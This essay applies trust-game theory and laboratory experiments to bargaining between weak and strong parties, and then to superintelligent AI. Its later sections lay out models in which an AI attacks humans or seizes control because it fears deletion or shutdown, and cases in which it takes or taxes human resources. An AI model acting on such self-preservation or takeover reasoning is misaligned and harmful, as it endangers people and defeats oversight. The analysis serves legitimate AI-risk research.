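A strong party can also hand over something valuable that it will lose if it cheats. In *Credible Commitments*, Williamson (1983) distinguishes such commitments, which both sides make to protect an exchange, from threats, which one side makes to gain an advantage in a conflict.

In a single round of the trust game, a bond of 4 is just enough to deter cheating, because it cuts the strong party's gain from cheating from 6 to 2, the same as from honest trade. If the parties expect to keep trading and δ is 0.5, a bond of 2 is enough, because a strong party that cheats also loses the future trade. A bond can compensate the victim too, but one just large enough to do that may be too small to deter cheating. A bond of 1 would cover the weak party's loss but still leave the strong party with 5 from cheating. Willingness to post a large bond is also evidence of good faith,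 because a party that plans to cheat expects to lose the bond.

This depends on who holds the bond. If the strong party can take it back by force, it is worth nothing. If the weak party holds it, the strong party has to worry that the weak party will invent a betrayal and keep it. With δ at 0.5, honest trade is worth only 2 to the weak party, so it would gain by walking away with a cash bond of 4. A bond that only the strong party valued, such as a family heirloom, would remove that temptation, but it couldn't compensate the weak party for a betrayal.

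A third party can hold the bond instead, as some online marketplaces hold a buyer's money until the seller ships the goods. The third party must be out of the strong party's reach and hard to bribe, and both conditions become less likely as the strong party's power grows.

Williamson observes that credible commitments usually involve irreversible, specialised investments. If the strong party builds a refinery that can process only the weak party's ore, the refinery loses its value when the ore stops coming. The refinery is then a hostage that the weak party doesn't need to hold, and it gives the weak party more leverage, provided the strong party can't take the ore by force.

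### Goods that are hard to keep or copy

Selling on credit protected ivory because the ivory was not yet there to take. Perishable goods offer similar but weaker protection. A thief can live for months on stolen grain, but most of a large store of fresh milk will spoil before anyone can drink it. Services leave even less to take, because nobody can steal next year's nursing or repairs.

Perishable goods leave the strong party less to seize, but the weak party can't store them either, so it loses more by holding out for long. A dairy farmer who refuses to sell must pour the milk away, while a grain farmer can wait for a better offer.

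Knowledge protects its owner only while it is hard to copy. If a company hands over a formula, the buyer can use it forever and the company has nothing left to withhold. The company would still have something to offer next time if it instead sent an engineer to solve each new problem. But keeping the knowledge in the engineer's head can make the engineer a target, and a strong party may use coercion to get it.

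### Signs that a deal is going wrong

The most useful warning sign is a rise in what the strong party could take today relative to what it will earn later from honest trade. Unpaid bills and full warehouses both increase what it could take, even if it has never missed a payment. The weak party should therefore decide at the start how much it is willing to risk, and stop delivering when it reaches that limit.

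Requests to change the terms also deserve attention. A strong party may ask to skip several steps after a few small successes, to pay after delivery instead of before, or to move a bond into a bank it controls. It may ask for written instructions for a process it used to pay the weak party to run. A debt that stays the same size however much the weak party delivers suggests that the lender doesn't intend to let the weak party pay it off.

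Each of these can have an innocent explanation, such as a cash shortage or a wish to save on paperwork. The weak party can usually go back to smaller deliveries or ask for more of the payment in advance, rather than end the trade. A strong party that wants the trade to last loses little by accepting these terms for a few rounds, but one that was about to cheat loses most of what it hoped to take.

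## Checking the theory against experiments with powerless partners

The theory so far has assumed that the strong party is selfish. Real people often treat the powerless better than selfishness would suggest, so a strong party that keeps a bargain may want future trade or may be kind. The difference matters to the weak party because a kind partner may stay honest even when the weak party has no more trade to offer, whereas a selfish one would not. Laboratory experiments can separate the two motives because the experimenter decides whether the players will meet again.

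### Kindness with nothing to gain

In a dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much of it to give to a second player, who can do nothing about the decision. A selfish dictator would give nothing. Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, pooled many such experiments and found that 64% of dictators gave something. The average gift was 28% of the money.

In some versions, the dictator can also take money from the second player. Engel found no significant difference, but Zhang and Ortmann rechecked the analysis in 2014 and found that people give significantly less when they can take. Strong parties outside the laboratory can often take, so 28% is probably too high an estimate of the kindness a powerless party should expect from them.

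In the ultimatum game, the second player can only accept the offer or reject it and leave both players with nothing. Across many experiments, offers average about 40% of the money, and the second player rejects about 16% of them. Even in a single round, being able to refuse seems to bring the weaker player more than kindness alone does. A purely selfish player would accept any offer above zero, so the threat works partly because people will give up money to turn down an offer they resent. Rejection lets them make the other player feel that resentment, which Hume's creatures could not do.

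Comparing separate experiments is risky, though. In the best-known kind of trust game, the first player sends any part of a sum, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to return. In *Trust games*, Johnson and Mislin (2011) collected 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. The amount people sent depended significantly on whether the experimenter paid them at random and whether their partner was simulated, and the amount they returned depended on the multiplier. In *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier survey of 84 games, they traced about 40% of the variation in trust and 30% in trustworthiness to differences in experimental design. So a convincing test has to change the players' prospects of playing together again while keeping the rest of the game the same.

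### Partners and strangers

*Repetition and Reputation* (Bohnet and Huck, 2004) reports a test of this kind with 312 people. If the weak player stayed out, they got 50 cents and the strong player got 10. If the weak player trusted and the strong player honoured the trust, the weak player got 80 and the strong player 40. If the strong player cheated, the weak player got 30 and the strong player 90. Trusting therefore paid only if strong players honoured at least 40% of the trust they received.

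For the first ten rounds, players in one group met a new partner each round and knew nothing about them. Players in a second group also met new partners, but the weak players could see how the strong players had behaved before. Players in a third group kept the same partner for all ten rounds. Everyone then played ten more rounds with strangers whose records they couldn't see. In the table, the average earned by trusting is calculated from the payoffs and how often strong players honoured that trust. A weak player who stayed out got 50.

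| First ten rounds | Weak players trusted | Strong players honoured | Average earned by trusting (cents) | Strong players honoured in the next ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown strangers | 32% | 30% | 45 | 18% |
| Strangers with a visible record | 43% | 55% | 57.5 | 18% |
| Same partner | 59% | 61% | 60.5 | 28% |

Some strong players were honest with strangers they would probably not meet again, but overall they cheated 70% of the time, too often to make trusting worthwhile. With a lasting partner, strong players honoured trust twice as often, though they still cheated in 39% of the rounds in which their partner trusted them. The prospect of future trade therefore seems to account for about half of their honesty with lasting partners.

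A visible record worked almost as well as a lasting partner, as the theory predicts for traders who deal only once. Weak players were slower to take advantage of it, trusting only 43% of the time even though trusting would have earned them more on average than staying out.

Lasting partners might also have been honest because they had come to like each other. The second ten rounds, after the pairs broke up, help to test this. The former partners' rate of honouring fell from 61% to 28%. The rate fell among the original strangers too, but the gap between the two groups shrank from 31 percentage points to 10, so most of the extra honesty disappeared once the incentive for it was gone. Bohnet and Huck think that the partnerships left behind some genuine trustworthiness, but the evidence for that is weak, since a direct comparison of the two groups' sessions can't rule out chance.

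The weak players apparently expected this. When strong players had been able to gain from a good reputation, weak players who had met more honesty in the first ten rounds were no more trusting in the next ten. The same caution makes sense when judging a bargain in which the strong party built its good record while it stood to lose by cheating.

Online sellers pose the same problem. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004), in *Trust among Internet Traders*, found that sellers' own wish to be trustworthy was not enough to sustain trade without a feedback system, but that this wish and feedback together largely solved the problem.

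### As the last round approaches

A second way to separate the motives is to compare early rounds with the last one, where the prospect of future trade can't explain any remaining honesty.

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, had people play an eight-period lending game. In each period, the lender chose whether to lend, and if they did, the borrower chose whether to repay or keep the money. Most borrowers earned more by keeping it, but the experimenters gave a few of them payoffs that made repaying better. Lenders knew how likely a borrower was to have these payoffs, but not which borrowers had them. After people had played the game many times, borrowers mostly repaid early in each game and defaulted more often towards the end, roughly as reputation theory predicts.

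But borrowers kept repaying for longer than the theory predicted. Camerer and Weigelt explain this by supposing that lenders privately expected a further 17% of borrowers to prefer repaying. If so, selfish borrowers could gain by appearing honest for longer, which means kindness and incentives reinforce each other.

Later experimenters got similar results with the same payoffs. When they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour shifted in a direction that the theory did not predict, even assuming that some borrowers were honest by nature. The theory is therefore a better guide to the overall pattern than to the exact round in which cheating will begin, so a weak party cannot safely plan to trade until just before that round and then leave.

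Engle-Warnick and Slonim (2006), in *Inferring repeated-game strategies from actions*, compared games with a known end to games without one. Both players started each round with 40 cents. If the weak player handed over its 40 cents, the experimenters doubled it, so the strong player had 120 cents. The strong player could return half of that, leaving each with 60, or keep everything. Fifty-six people first played 20 open-ended games, where each round had an 80% chance of leading to another. They then played 20 games of exactly five rounds, with a new random pairing for each game.

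In the five-round games, strong players cheated in 44% of the last rounds in which their partner trusted them. Trust was already less common in the fourth and fifth rounds than in the second, and it fell further in those rounds as people gained experience.

The other 56% were honest in the last round, compared with 30% of the strong players who faced unknown strangers in the earlier experiment. The payoffs may explain part of the difference. Honesty gave both players 60 cents in one experiment, but in the other it left the strong player with half as much as the weak one. Weak players also tended to stop trusting partners who had cheated them, so those who still trusted in the last round mostly had partners with good records. The 56% is therefore not an estimate of how many people are honest by nature.

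Strong players also became more likely to cheat in later rounds of the open-ended games, although the chance of another round was always 80%. Engle-Warnick and Slonim suspect that many of them wrongly felt that the end was getting closer. A strong party can start cheating because it thinks a relationship is nearly over, even if the weak party does not intend to leave.

### Whether people carry out the threat

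The open-ended games also show whether weak players withdraw after a betrayal. By the patience condition, the threat of permanent withdrawal could deter a selfish strong player from betrayal if the chance of another round was at least 75%, so the 80% chance the experimenters used was just enough.

Grim trigger matched every choice the weak player made in about 70% of the games, more than any other single strategy. This does not strongly support the theory, because in many games the partner never cheated or cheated too late for the weak player to respond. In the sample where grim trigger matched 72% of games, trusting every time would have matched 61%. Weak players' choices after a betrayal are better evidence. If the partner had cheated earlier in the same game, the odds that the weak player would trust again fell by about 98%.

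So people do carry out the threat to refuse, at least when refusing costs little. It cost a weak player at most 20 cents a round, and only until the next game, when players got new partners. The players were also anonymous, so a strong player who had cheated couldn't apologise or offer compensation. The experiment doesn't show whether a weak party would hold out when the two sides can talk and both would gain by resuming trade.

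Weak players gained by threatening to withdraw their trust. In the last ten open-ended games, those whose choices fitted grim trigger averaged 52 cents a round. They would have earned 40 cents by never trusting and 60 if every partner had been honest throughout.

### When traders choose their partners

Weak players in those experiments had to accept whichever partner the experimenter gave them. In *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004) let traders choose their partners by making public offers to anyone or private offers to a particular trader. The experimenters enforced contracts in some markets, while in others a trader could promise good quality and deliver bad.

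Where nobody enforced contracts, most trades began with private offers, and the partners divided the gains equally. Traders punished poor quality by ending the relationship, and Brown and colleagues found that this was a powerful way to enforce good conduct. Successful relationships had generous terms and high quality from the start. When contracts were enforced, traders didn't share the gains generously, most trades were one-off, and people didn't care whom they dealt with.

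The generous terms fit Shapiro's calculation that an honest seller has to earn a premium, which the traders apparently discovered themselves. But the successful relationships did not start small, even though a weak party that couldn't withstand an early betrayal should start that way.

In laboratory experiments, giving cheats other possible partners has harmed cooperation less than the biological evidence might suggest. Brown and Zehnder found in 2007 that borrowers and lenders still formed lasting relationships when lenders competed and a borrower who defaulted could approach another lender. One possible reason is that a new lender has no experience of the borrower, so the borrower has to earn trust again. A strong party that could keep its good reputation when it changed partners would risk less by cheating.

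### When the cheat can manage alone

In most repeated trust games, a strong player who cheats keeps one round's money but then depends on the weak player for more. A host country that has learned to run a foreign company's mine is in a better position because it no longer depends on the company in this way. Brown and Serra-Garcia (2016) recreated the host country's position in a laboratory with 186 students in the Netherlands and California, in *The Threat of Exclusion and Implicit Contracting*.

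A lender and a borrower were paired for seven periods. In each period, the lender could lend up to 10 points and name a repayment, and whatever the borrower invested tripled. The borrower could then repay or default, and the lender's only response to a default was to stop lending. In one version, a borrower who defaulted had to spend the proceeds at once and needed a new loan to invest again. In the other, the borrower kept the loan as capital and could go on investing it without the lender.

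The table gives a borrower's total gain over seven periods if every loan is 10 and the lender asks for 20 back, which splits the profit equally. The lender stops lending after a default.

| What the borrower does | Must spend the proceeds | Keeps the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Repays every loan | 70 | 70 |
| Repays six loans and defaults on the last | 90 | 90 |
| Defaults on the first loan | 30 | 150 |

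Defaulting early leaves the borrower worse off in the first version but is the most profitable choice in the second, where the capital earns 20 points a period and an honest borrower earns only 10. On these terms, the threat to stop lending can't deter a selfish borrower. The lender would have to start with small loans and offer larger ones later, so that the borrower had more to gain by waiting.

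The results matched this reasoning fairly well. When borrowers had to spend the proceeds, the borrower accepted and repaid a loan in each of the first five periods in 48% of relationships. When they could keep the capital, that share was 12%, and the average loan fell from 6.9 points to 5.

Defaults caused only part of the damage. In the version where borrowers could keep the capital, about 24 in every 100 pairs had a loan end in default in the first period, compared with 14 in the other version. Another 32 in every 100 made no loan at all, compared with 12, because the lender offered nothing or the borrower refused the terms. Loans that were never made therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the difference in successful first loans. A weak party that fears exploitation can lose more by staying away than through exploitation itself, and a count of betrayals would miss this loss.

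Among borrowers who accepted a first loan and could keep the capital, 65% repaid it. In a separate one-off trust game, fewer than 15% of the people who played borrowers behaved as if they cared only about money. A lender who considered only the incentives would therefore have been too pessimistic about the first loan, but right to doubt that the arrangement would last.

Lenders were also less strict than grim trigger requires. When a relationship failed in the first period, they made a new offer in the second 61% of the time if borrowers could keep the capital and 72% if they couldn't. (These failures include refused offers as well as defaults.)

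Brown and Serra-Garcia then gave each borrower two competing lenders. Interest rates fell, and letting borrowers keep the capital caused fewer early failures than before. Borrowers who repaid kept more of the profit at the lower rates, so they had less to gain by defaulting. This supports the earlier point that a weak party can lose its protection by bargaining too hard.

These experiments test whether withholding can restrain a strong party when refusing is safe, which it may not be for a real weak party. The experimenter's software prevented the borrower from forcing the lender to lend or seizing the points that the lender had kept back. The stakes were also modest, with average earnings of about €21 or $30 for an hour and a half. Someone who repays a few dollars out of decency might not do the same when something as valuable as a mine is at stake.

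### What language models can add

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2024) compared people, simple learning programs and ChatGPT in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, varying the reward for mutual cooperation and the discount factor (δ). A player who cheated a cooperative partner got 50, and mutual defection gave each player 25. If mutual cooperation gave each player 40, for example, grim trigger could sustain it only when δ was at least 0.4, so a selfish player should behave differently at 0.3 and at 0.8.

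The learning programs began with no strategy and gradually settled on the choices that had brought them the most reward. They learned to cooperate only when an equilibrium could support it, and did so more often when the reward for cooperating was higher or the future counted for more. People responded to the same changes, but some cooperated even when it was against their interest. ChatGPT cooperated about as often as people did when rewards and discount factors were moderate, but it hardly responded when the researchers changed either one.

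ChatGPT did not cooperate because of the prospect of future rewards, according to the test that separates kindness from incentives, but that doesn't prove it was kind. Language models learn from human writing, which includes a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma, and developers then train chatbots to be helpful and polite. Either could lead a chatbot to give cooperative answers without weighing payoffs. The payoffs were also only numbers in a prompt. The students took real money home, and rewards changed how the learning programs behaved, but ChatGPT gained nothing from a high score. Its answers show how it responds to a description of incentives, and an AI system might act differently when something it was pursuing was at stake.

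Both players in the experiment had equal power, so it doesn't show how a model treats a partner that can only refuse. It also tested ChatGPT as it was in 2024. More capable models may follow the payoffs better, so their reliability as partners could depend more on whether honesty gives them the higher payoff.

A more useful experiment would put a model in the strong party's position in a trust game and change one condition at a time. For instance, the experimenters could remove the weak player's ability to leave, tell the model that a replacement is waiting, or tell it that the current round is the last. If the model then cheated more, its earlier honesty must have depended on the weak player's leverage.

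If the model stayed equally honest, its training would be the more likely explanation, at least in situations like the test. The weak party would then be relying on habits that the model might not show when the stakes were real. Whoever controlled the model could also train those habits away without the weak party knowing.

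## Judging whether a superintelligence would trade or take

Unlike the borrowers in the laboratory, a superintelligence might be able to take everything the other side owns. A lawyer and a philosopher, and separately an economist, have recently modeled whether it would do so if it cared only about its own goals.

### Ordinary contracts as a way to avoid war

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from current law, which treats an AI system as its developer's property. The developer may therefore delete or retrain it for pursuing goals the developer doesn't share. A capable AI would expect this and might try to disable humans first, and humans would expect that too. In the table, "attack" means anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, including shutting an AI down.

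| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack and get 1,000, although peace would have given them 3,000. A peace treaty wouldn't help, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it.

Giving AIs a right not to be deleted is also unreliable. In one version of the model, the right leaves an exploited AI with 1,500 and humans with 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to attacking, which would give it 1,000, and humans prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack is worth only 3,999 to begin with, humans can't give the AI more than 1,000 and still keep the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. Humans also give something up whenever they respect the right, so the AI has reason to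 doubt that they will keep respecting it.

Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AIs should be able to own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. An AI could then, for example, design a vaccine in exchange for computing power from humans. Each side's payoff is 3 if both honour the deal and 1 if neither does. A side that takes the goods and gives nothing back gets 5 without courts but only 2 with them, so with courts both sides honour the deal.

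An attack yields 5,000 but can happen only once. Trade yields 3 each round, so after 1,667 rounds it has yielded 5,001, more than the attack.

By the patience condition, if δ were at least 0.5, the threat to stop trading would deter cheating on these small deals even without courts. In the interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan asked whether reputation could replace contracts. Salib replied that reputation works best in small communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly, and that an AI without legal rights could lose all its earnings to its owner. The courts in this proposal therefore protect the AI from humans as well as humans from the AI.

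The proposal is meant for AIs of moderate power, which humans can't reliably control but might still defeat in a war. If the first AIs considered for rights can already defeat humans while losing almost nothing, and need nothing from them, Salib and Goldstein say, "We are dead either way." They think even a superintelligence might not be in that position, if it would still lose a lot by fighting humans or still found human work useful.

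### How much trade must lie ahead

In the model, an AI that attacks gets 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned from trade. A real AI would presumably keep its earlier earnings, so whenever it considered attacking, it would compare a further 5,000 with the trade still to come. It would prefer trade only if it expected at least 1,667 more rounds, so having already traded that many times would not make it safe.

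This affects a smaller example in the appendix to Salib and Goldstein's article. The game lasts three rounds, each round of trade yields 4, and attacking a peaceful opponent yields 10. In the example, trade lasts to the end because it yields 12 in total, while an attacker finishes with 10. But an AI that kept the 8 it had earned in the first two rounds would finish with 18 by attacking in the third. Humans would foresee this, and the same reasoning would then rule out peace in each earlier round. Salib and Goldstein say elsewhere that trade is stable only if the number of rounds isn't fixed in advance.

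They also ignore discounting, which, according to a footnote, would generally just mean more rounds. That is true only if the AI is patient enough. Trading forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only when δ is at least 0.9994. When δ is 0.99, trading forever is worth 300, so no number of rounds is enough to reach 5,000.

How patient the AI must be depends on how often the two sides trade. If they traded once a year, the AI would have to give a payoff a thousand years away more than half the weight of one today. If they traded every day, it would only have to give next year's payoffs about 80% of the weight of this year's. Salib and Goldstein call their numbers schematic, so the exact threshold means little. It is more useful to compare a year's gains from trade with the total gain from an attack. With daily trade, a year brings in 1,095, about a fifth of the 5,000 from an attack.

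Trade might also end for reasons unrelated to patience. If it has a chance p of stopping for good in each round, even an AI that didn't discount the future would value it at only 3/p, which is 300 when p is 1%. Trade is worth at least as much as an attack only if p is no more than 0.06%.

### When patience makes an attack more likely

Humans might end the trade themselves by shutting the AI down. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that earns r in each round it is running and faces a chance p of shutdown each round. If it cooperates, its expected total is

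r / (1 − δ(1 − p))

It can instead seize control at a one-time cost of C. It earns nothing in that round but r in every later one, with no risk of shutdown, which is worth

−C + δr / (1 − δ)

With δ at 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown, cooperation is worth about 50r and seizing control is worth 99r − C. The AI therefore seizes control unless doing so costs more than about 49r. Without the risk of shutdown, cooperation would be worth 100r and the AI would have no reason to seize control.

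A more patient AI is more dangerous in this model. As the discount factor δ approaches 1, the value of seizing control grows without limit, but the value of cooperating never exceeds 100r. Salib and Goldstein's argument requires an AI with a δ of at least 0.9994, and such an AI would therefore be very reluctant to accept even a small risk of shutdown.

Saklakov assumes that the AI always succeeds in seizing control and earns as much afterwards as before. If it instead relied on human work and would keep only a tenth of its income after seizing control, it would cooperate at a δ of 0.99, because seizing control would be worth less than 10r. At a δ of 0.999, however, cooperation would be worth about 91r and seizing control nearly 100r, minus the cost. So even an AI that depends heavily on humans might attack them if it were very patient and they might switch it off.

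A half-working off switch may be worse than none if it threatens the AI without making an attack risky, because the threat gives the AI a reason to strike first. Humans who could only stop trading would not give it that reason. Salib and Goldstein are more hopeful, and think even an unreliable switch would deter an attack because the AI might lose. Which effect is stronger depends on whether humans could still use the switch once an attack had begun, or only before it.

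### Trusting the other side to stay peaceful

Even if trade is worth more than 5,000, mutual attack remains an equilibrium in Salib and Goldstein's game, because a side that trades while the other attacks gets 0 instead of the 1,000 it would get by attacking too. The AI might therefore attack only because it fears that humans will.

Let V be the total value of trade to the AI, and q the probability it gives to humans choosing trade. Trading is then worth qV, while attacking is worth 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q). Trading is at least as good if

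q ≥ 1,000 / (V − 4,000)

| Value of future trade (V) | How sure the AI must be that humans will trade |
|---|---|
| 5,001 (1,667 rounds) | 99.9% |
| 6,000 (2,000 rounds) | 50% |
| 10,000 | 17% |
| 30,000 (endless trade with δ at 0.9999) | 4% |

At 1,667 rounds, the slightest doubt about humans would tip the AI towards attacking. Salib and Goldstein suggest reducing that doubt by granting AIs rights early, while humans can still easily exploit them. Humans would be giving up real profit, which makes the gesture more convincing than a promise. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) supports the same approach, criticising a one-round model of humans and AI as "too static" because it leaves humans no chance to show that they are willing to cooperate. However, granting rights early gives humans no evidence about how the AI will behave once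 it is stronger.

Filan argued to Salib that developers can probably improve an AI much faster than people can improve themselves, so both sides might foresee a day when the AI could win easily. Humans would want to attack before then, and the AI would want to attack before humans did. Salib agreed that if both sides could foresee a war, or an end to useful trade, they would fight now. But he replied that the end of useful trade might be too distant or uncertain to affect anyone's plans, since human work could stay useful for longer than most people expect.

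He also pointed out that the United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources without serious military resistance, but mostly prefers to trade for coffee and other goods. This shows that a strong country may leave a weak one alone even when it would win a war. But voters, laws and other countries also restrain the United States, and it would still need people to grow the coffee.

Salib and Goldstein cite broader evidence that trade discourages violence. A 1999 review counted about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as linking it to conflict. In a randomised experiment by Jha and Shayo, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings concern people and countries that could not easily replace the other side's workers, but a superintelligence might be able to.

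### What the AI would earn after an attack

In Salib and Goldstein's game, trade pays in every round but an attack pays only once. A successful attacker would own factories, mines and power stations, and these could go on producing. Suppose that an attack brings in 5,000 at once and then y in every later round. Trade is at least as good only if

δ ≥ 4,997 / (5,000 − y)

The threshold is 0.9994 when y is 0 and 0.9998 when y is 2. When y is 3 or more, the AI does better by attacking, however patient it is, as in the earlier seizure game. If the 5,000 already included everything the assets will ever produce, a more patient AI would value them at more than 5,000, but the model keeps the figure fixed.

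Salib and Goldstein reply that wars destroy resources. If a war between equals would destroy a fifth of all resources, each side could expect to end up with only 40% of them, so both would gain from any peaceful division that gave them more. They suggest increasing these losses further, for instance with a system that would cripple advanced chip production if an AI attacked. They would also forbid AIs with rights from improving their own abilities without human oversight, and take away money or the right to make certain deals if they disobeyed. All these measures require humans to be able to inflict harm or run working courts, so they don't help humans who can only withhold cooperation.

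Salib and Goldstein concede that if humans had nothing left to offer, the AI would do best to seize their resources. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a draft forum post from 2025, tests this idea by changing the payoffs in Salib and Goldstein's one-round game. In one version, AI helps manage supply chains and electricity grids, but humans still run the power plants and data centres. The AI gets 4,000 from attacking peaceful humans and 3,500 from peace, so it attacks. In another version, the AI also needs human workers to expand and maintain its data centres. This lowers its payoff from attacking to 3,000, compared with 4,000 from peace, so peace becomes an equilibrium, though mutual attack remains one too.

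These payoffs are assumed rather than estimated, but they show that close economic ties protect humans only if the AI would be worse off without those ties.

### Thompson's four cases

Salib and Goldstein's AI might lose a war with humans. Thompson starts with an AI that a government can still punish, then considers three cases in which it is too strong for that. In the example, the AI wants to make paperclips and needs zinc that humans own. Its possible payoffs are:

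- S, from taking all the zinc in one round.
- T, from taking only part of it each round.
- s, in each later round after it has once taken everything.
- E, from buying the zinc honestly.
- I, from ignoring humans and using its resources elsewhere.

When humans can punish theft, they will do so only if punishment costs them less than the theft. If a theft would cost them 5 and punishing it by recovering the zinc and fining the AI would cost 3, their threat to punish is credible, so the AI trades. If punishment would cost 8, humans would put up with the theft, so the AI steals.

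In the second case, humans can no longer punish the AI but can move some of their production to a rival superintelligence. Thompson assumes that S is greater than T, T greater than s, and s greater than E. An AI that takes part of the zinc gets T in every round. If it takes everything, humans leave and it gets S once, then s in every later round. Taking only part is at least as good if

T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ)

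which simplifies to

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose an AI gains 100 (S) in the first period and 20 (s) in each later period if it takes everything. It gains 40 (T) per period if it takes only part, and 10 (E) per period if it trades honestly. The AI then takes only part as long as its discount factor, δ, is at least 0.75. With δ at 0.8, taking only part is worth 200 in total, taking everything is worth 180, and honest trade is worth only 50.

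The third case is a single ruler whom humans can't escape. The condition is the same, but here s is low because people who have lost everything have less reason to produce zinc, or may have lost the means to do so. A patient ruler therefore taxes people instead of taking everything, as Olson's stationary bandit does.

In the last case, the AI has only one chance to deal with humans. They produce just enough to live on, as villagers did when robbers threatened them, and the AI has to pay in advance if it wants more. The payoffs now run from S down through E and I to s, so raiding people who have almost nothing is worse than ignoring them. The AI pays if

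β ≥ I / E

where β is the weight it gives to zinc delivered later, compared with zinc delivered now. If the zinc is worth 10 and ignoring humans is worth 6, β must be at least 0.6. If the AI finds a better use for its resources, worth 9, the threshold rises to 0.9. Once ignoring humans is worth 10, it won't pay however patient it is.

| What humans can do | What a patient AI does | What an impatient AI does | Patience needed in the example |
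|---|---|---|---|
| Punish theft at an acceptable cost | Trades | Trades | none |
| Move production to a rival | Takes part | Takes everything | δ of 0.75 |
| Nothing | Taxes | Takes everything | δ of 0.75 |
| Produce only enough to live on | Pays in advance | Ignores them | β of 0.6 |

### Restraint without a bargain

Thompson concludes that catastrophe "is not a foregone conclusion", because a superintelligence may have good reasons not to take everything. The argument supports this but doesn't show that the AI would keep a bargain. Like the single ruler, an AI with a rival nearby never trades, no matter how patient it is, and people do better to accept this than to resist or leave.

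Humans under such an AI would have no agreement to rely on. If the AI found a way to take 60 a round without reducing production, it would do so. It would then look safer by the model's condition, because the patience needed for restraint would fall from 0.75 to 0.5, even though people would be losing more every round.

Thompson says slavery fits the same model. A patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if these increased output, and would have no reason for cruelty that reduced it. But some cruelty increases output. Acemoglu and Wolitzky found that more productive employers used more coercion, so an AI's interest in human output does not guarantee that it would treat people well.

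Competition could produce honest trade under different assumptions. Suppose a rival superintelligence deals honestly with anyone who comes, and honest trade is worth 30 a round to the local AI rather than 10. Humans can then credibly threaten to leave after any theft, because they lose nothing by moving. The local AI would get 30 a round from honest trade, or 100 once from theft and 20 a round afterwards, so it would trade honestly if δ were at least 0.875. For this to work, humans need somewhere better to go, and the superintelligences must not collude.

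*Against Coercion* (2026) offers another reason to hope that several superintelligences would be safer than one. It proposes giving AIs legal ownership of the computers they need and of their own weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine how they behave). It argues that AIs would respect such a system partly because they would need protection from each other. But they could agree to respect each other's property and exclude humans from the agreement, which would leave humans in the same position as Hume's powerless creatures.

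Humans get their highest payoff in the case Thompson calls the bleakest, in which the AI has no long-term stake in humanity, provided the AI is patient enough to pay in advance. They do better than under a single ruler that expects to tax them forever, because Thompson lets them choose how much to produce in the first case but not in the second. If an AI with no long-term stake could force people to work, it would not need to pay them either.

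### An AI that needs nothing from humans

Thompson argues that the worst outcome requires three failures at once: humans can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. This leaves out the case where the AI can replace human workers. Suppose the AI in the taxing example could take over the mines, run them itself, and get 45 a round. It earns only 40 from taxing people, so it would take everything however patient it was. A rival superintelligence that could also do without human workers would have no selfish reason to offer them better terms.

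Producing little would not protect people if the AI wanted something they already had. Villagers could leave their ivory ungathered, but they had no way to withhold the land they lived on. Thompson's credit arrangement works only if people who produce just enough to live on have nothing else worth taking.

Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI that harms people only as a side effect, for example by polluting. Humans might offer it something in return for causing less harm, but an AI that could meet all its own needs might have no use for anything they could offer.

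Salib and Goldstein's trade and all four of Thompson's cases assume that the AI wants output that only humans will produce, or that would cost it too much to produce itself. Anyone judging such a bargain should compare what the AI earns each year from dealing with willing human workers to what it could earn without them. If it could earn as much without them, greater patience on its part would not protect humans. All three writers expect human work to remain valuable because an AI's computing power may be worth too much to spend on routine jobs.

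## Judging whether humans would still have something to withhold

The hope that a superintelligence would keep hiring people rests on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Salib and Goldstein explain it with a lawyer, Alice, who bills clients $1,000 an hour, and an accountant, Betty, who charges $300 to prepare Alice's tax return in an hour. Alice could do it herself in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost legal work, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty.

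Economists call the $500 Alice's opportunity cost, the value of what she gives up by doing the return herself. If Betty refuses to do it, Alice loses only $200, however much she earns from the rest of her work. Betty could ask for a fee of up to $500, but the higher the fee, the less Alice would lose if Betty refused.

### Short of chips or short of energy

The economist Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, used the same principle to argue that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI outperformed them at everything. In Smith's example, an AI using a certain amount of computing power creates $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, and a human doctor creates only $200. But the same computing power would create $2,000 in an hour as an electrical engineer, so it makes sense to use it for engineering and leave the medical work to the human.

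*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, objects that the principle relies on simplifying assumptions that break down with strong AI. For example, Alice is short of time, while an AI can copy itself and do many jobs at once. Salib and Goldstein accept this, but point out that every copy needs chips and electricity. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It is better than people at maintaining its own computers, but maintenance uses resources it could spend on the search.

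If this AI is short of chips, it gains by hiring people, because people don't run on chips. In exchange, it can give them things it can easily provide, such as electricity or a vaccine formula. If it is short of energy, people are a burden, because keeping them alive takes more energy than the AI would use to do the work itself. Salib and Goldstein conclude that it would then do best to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

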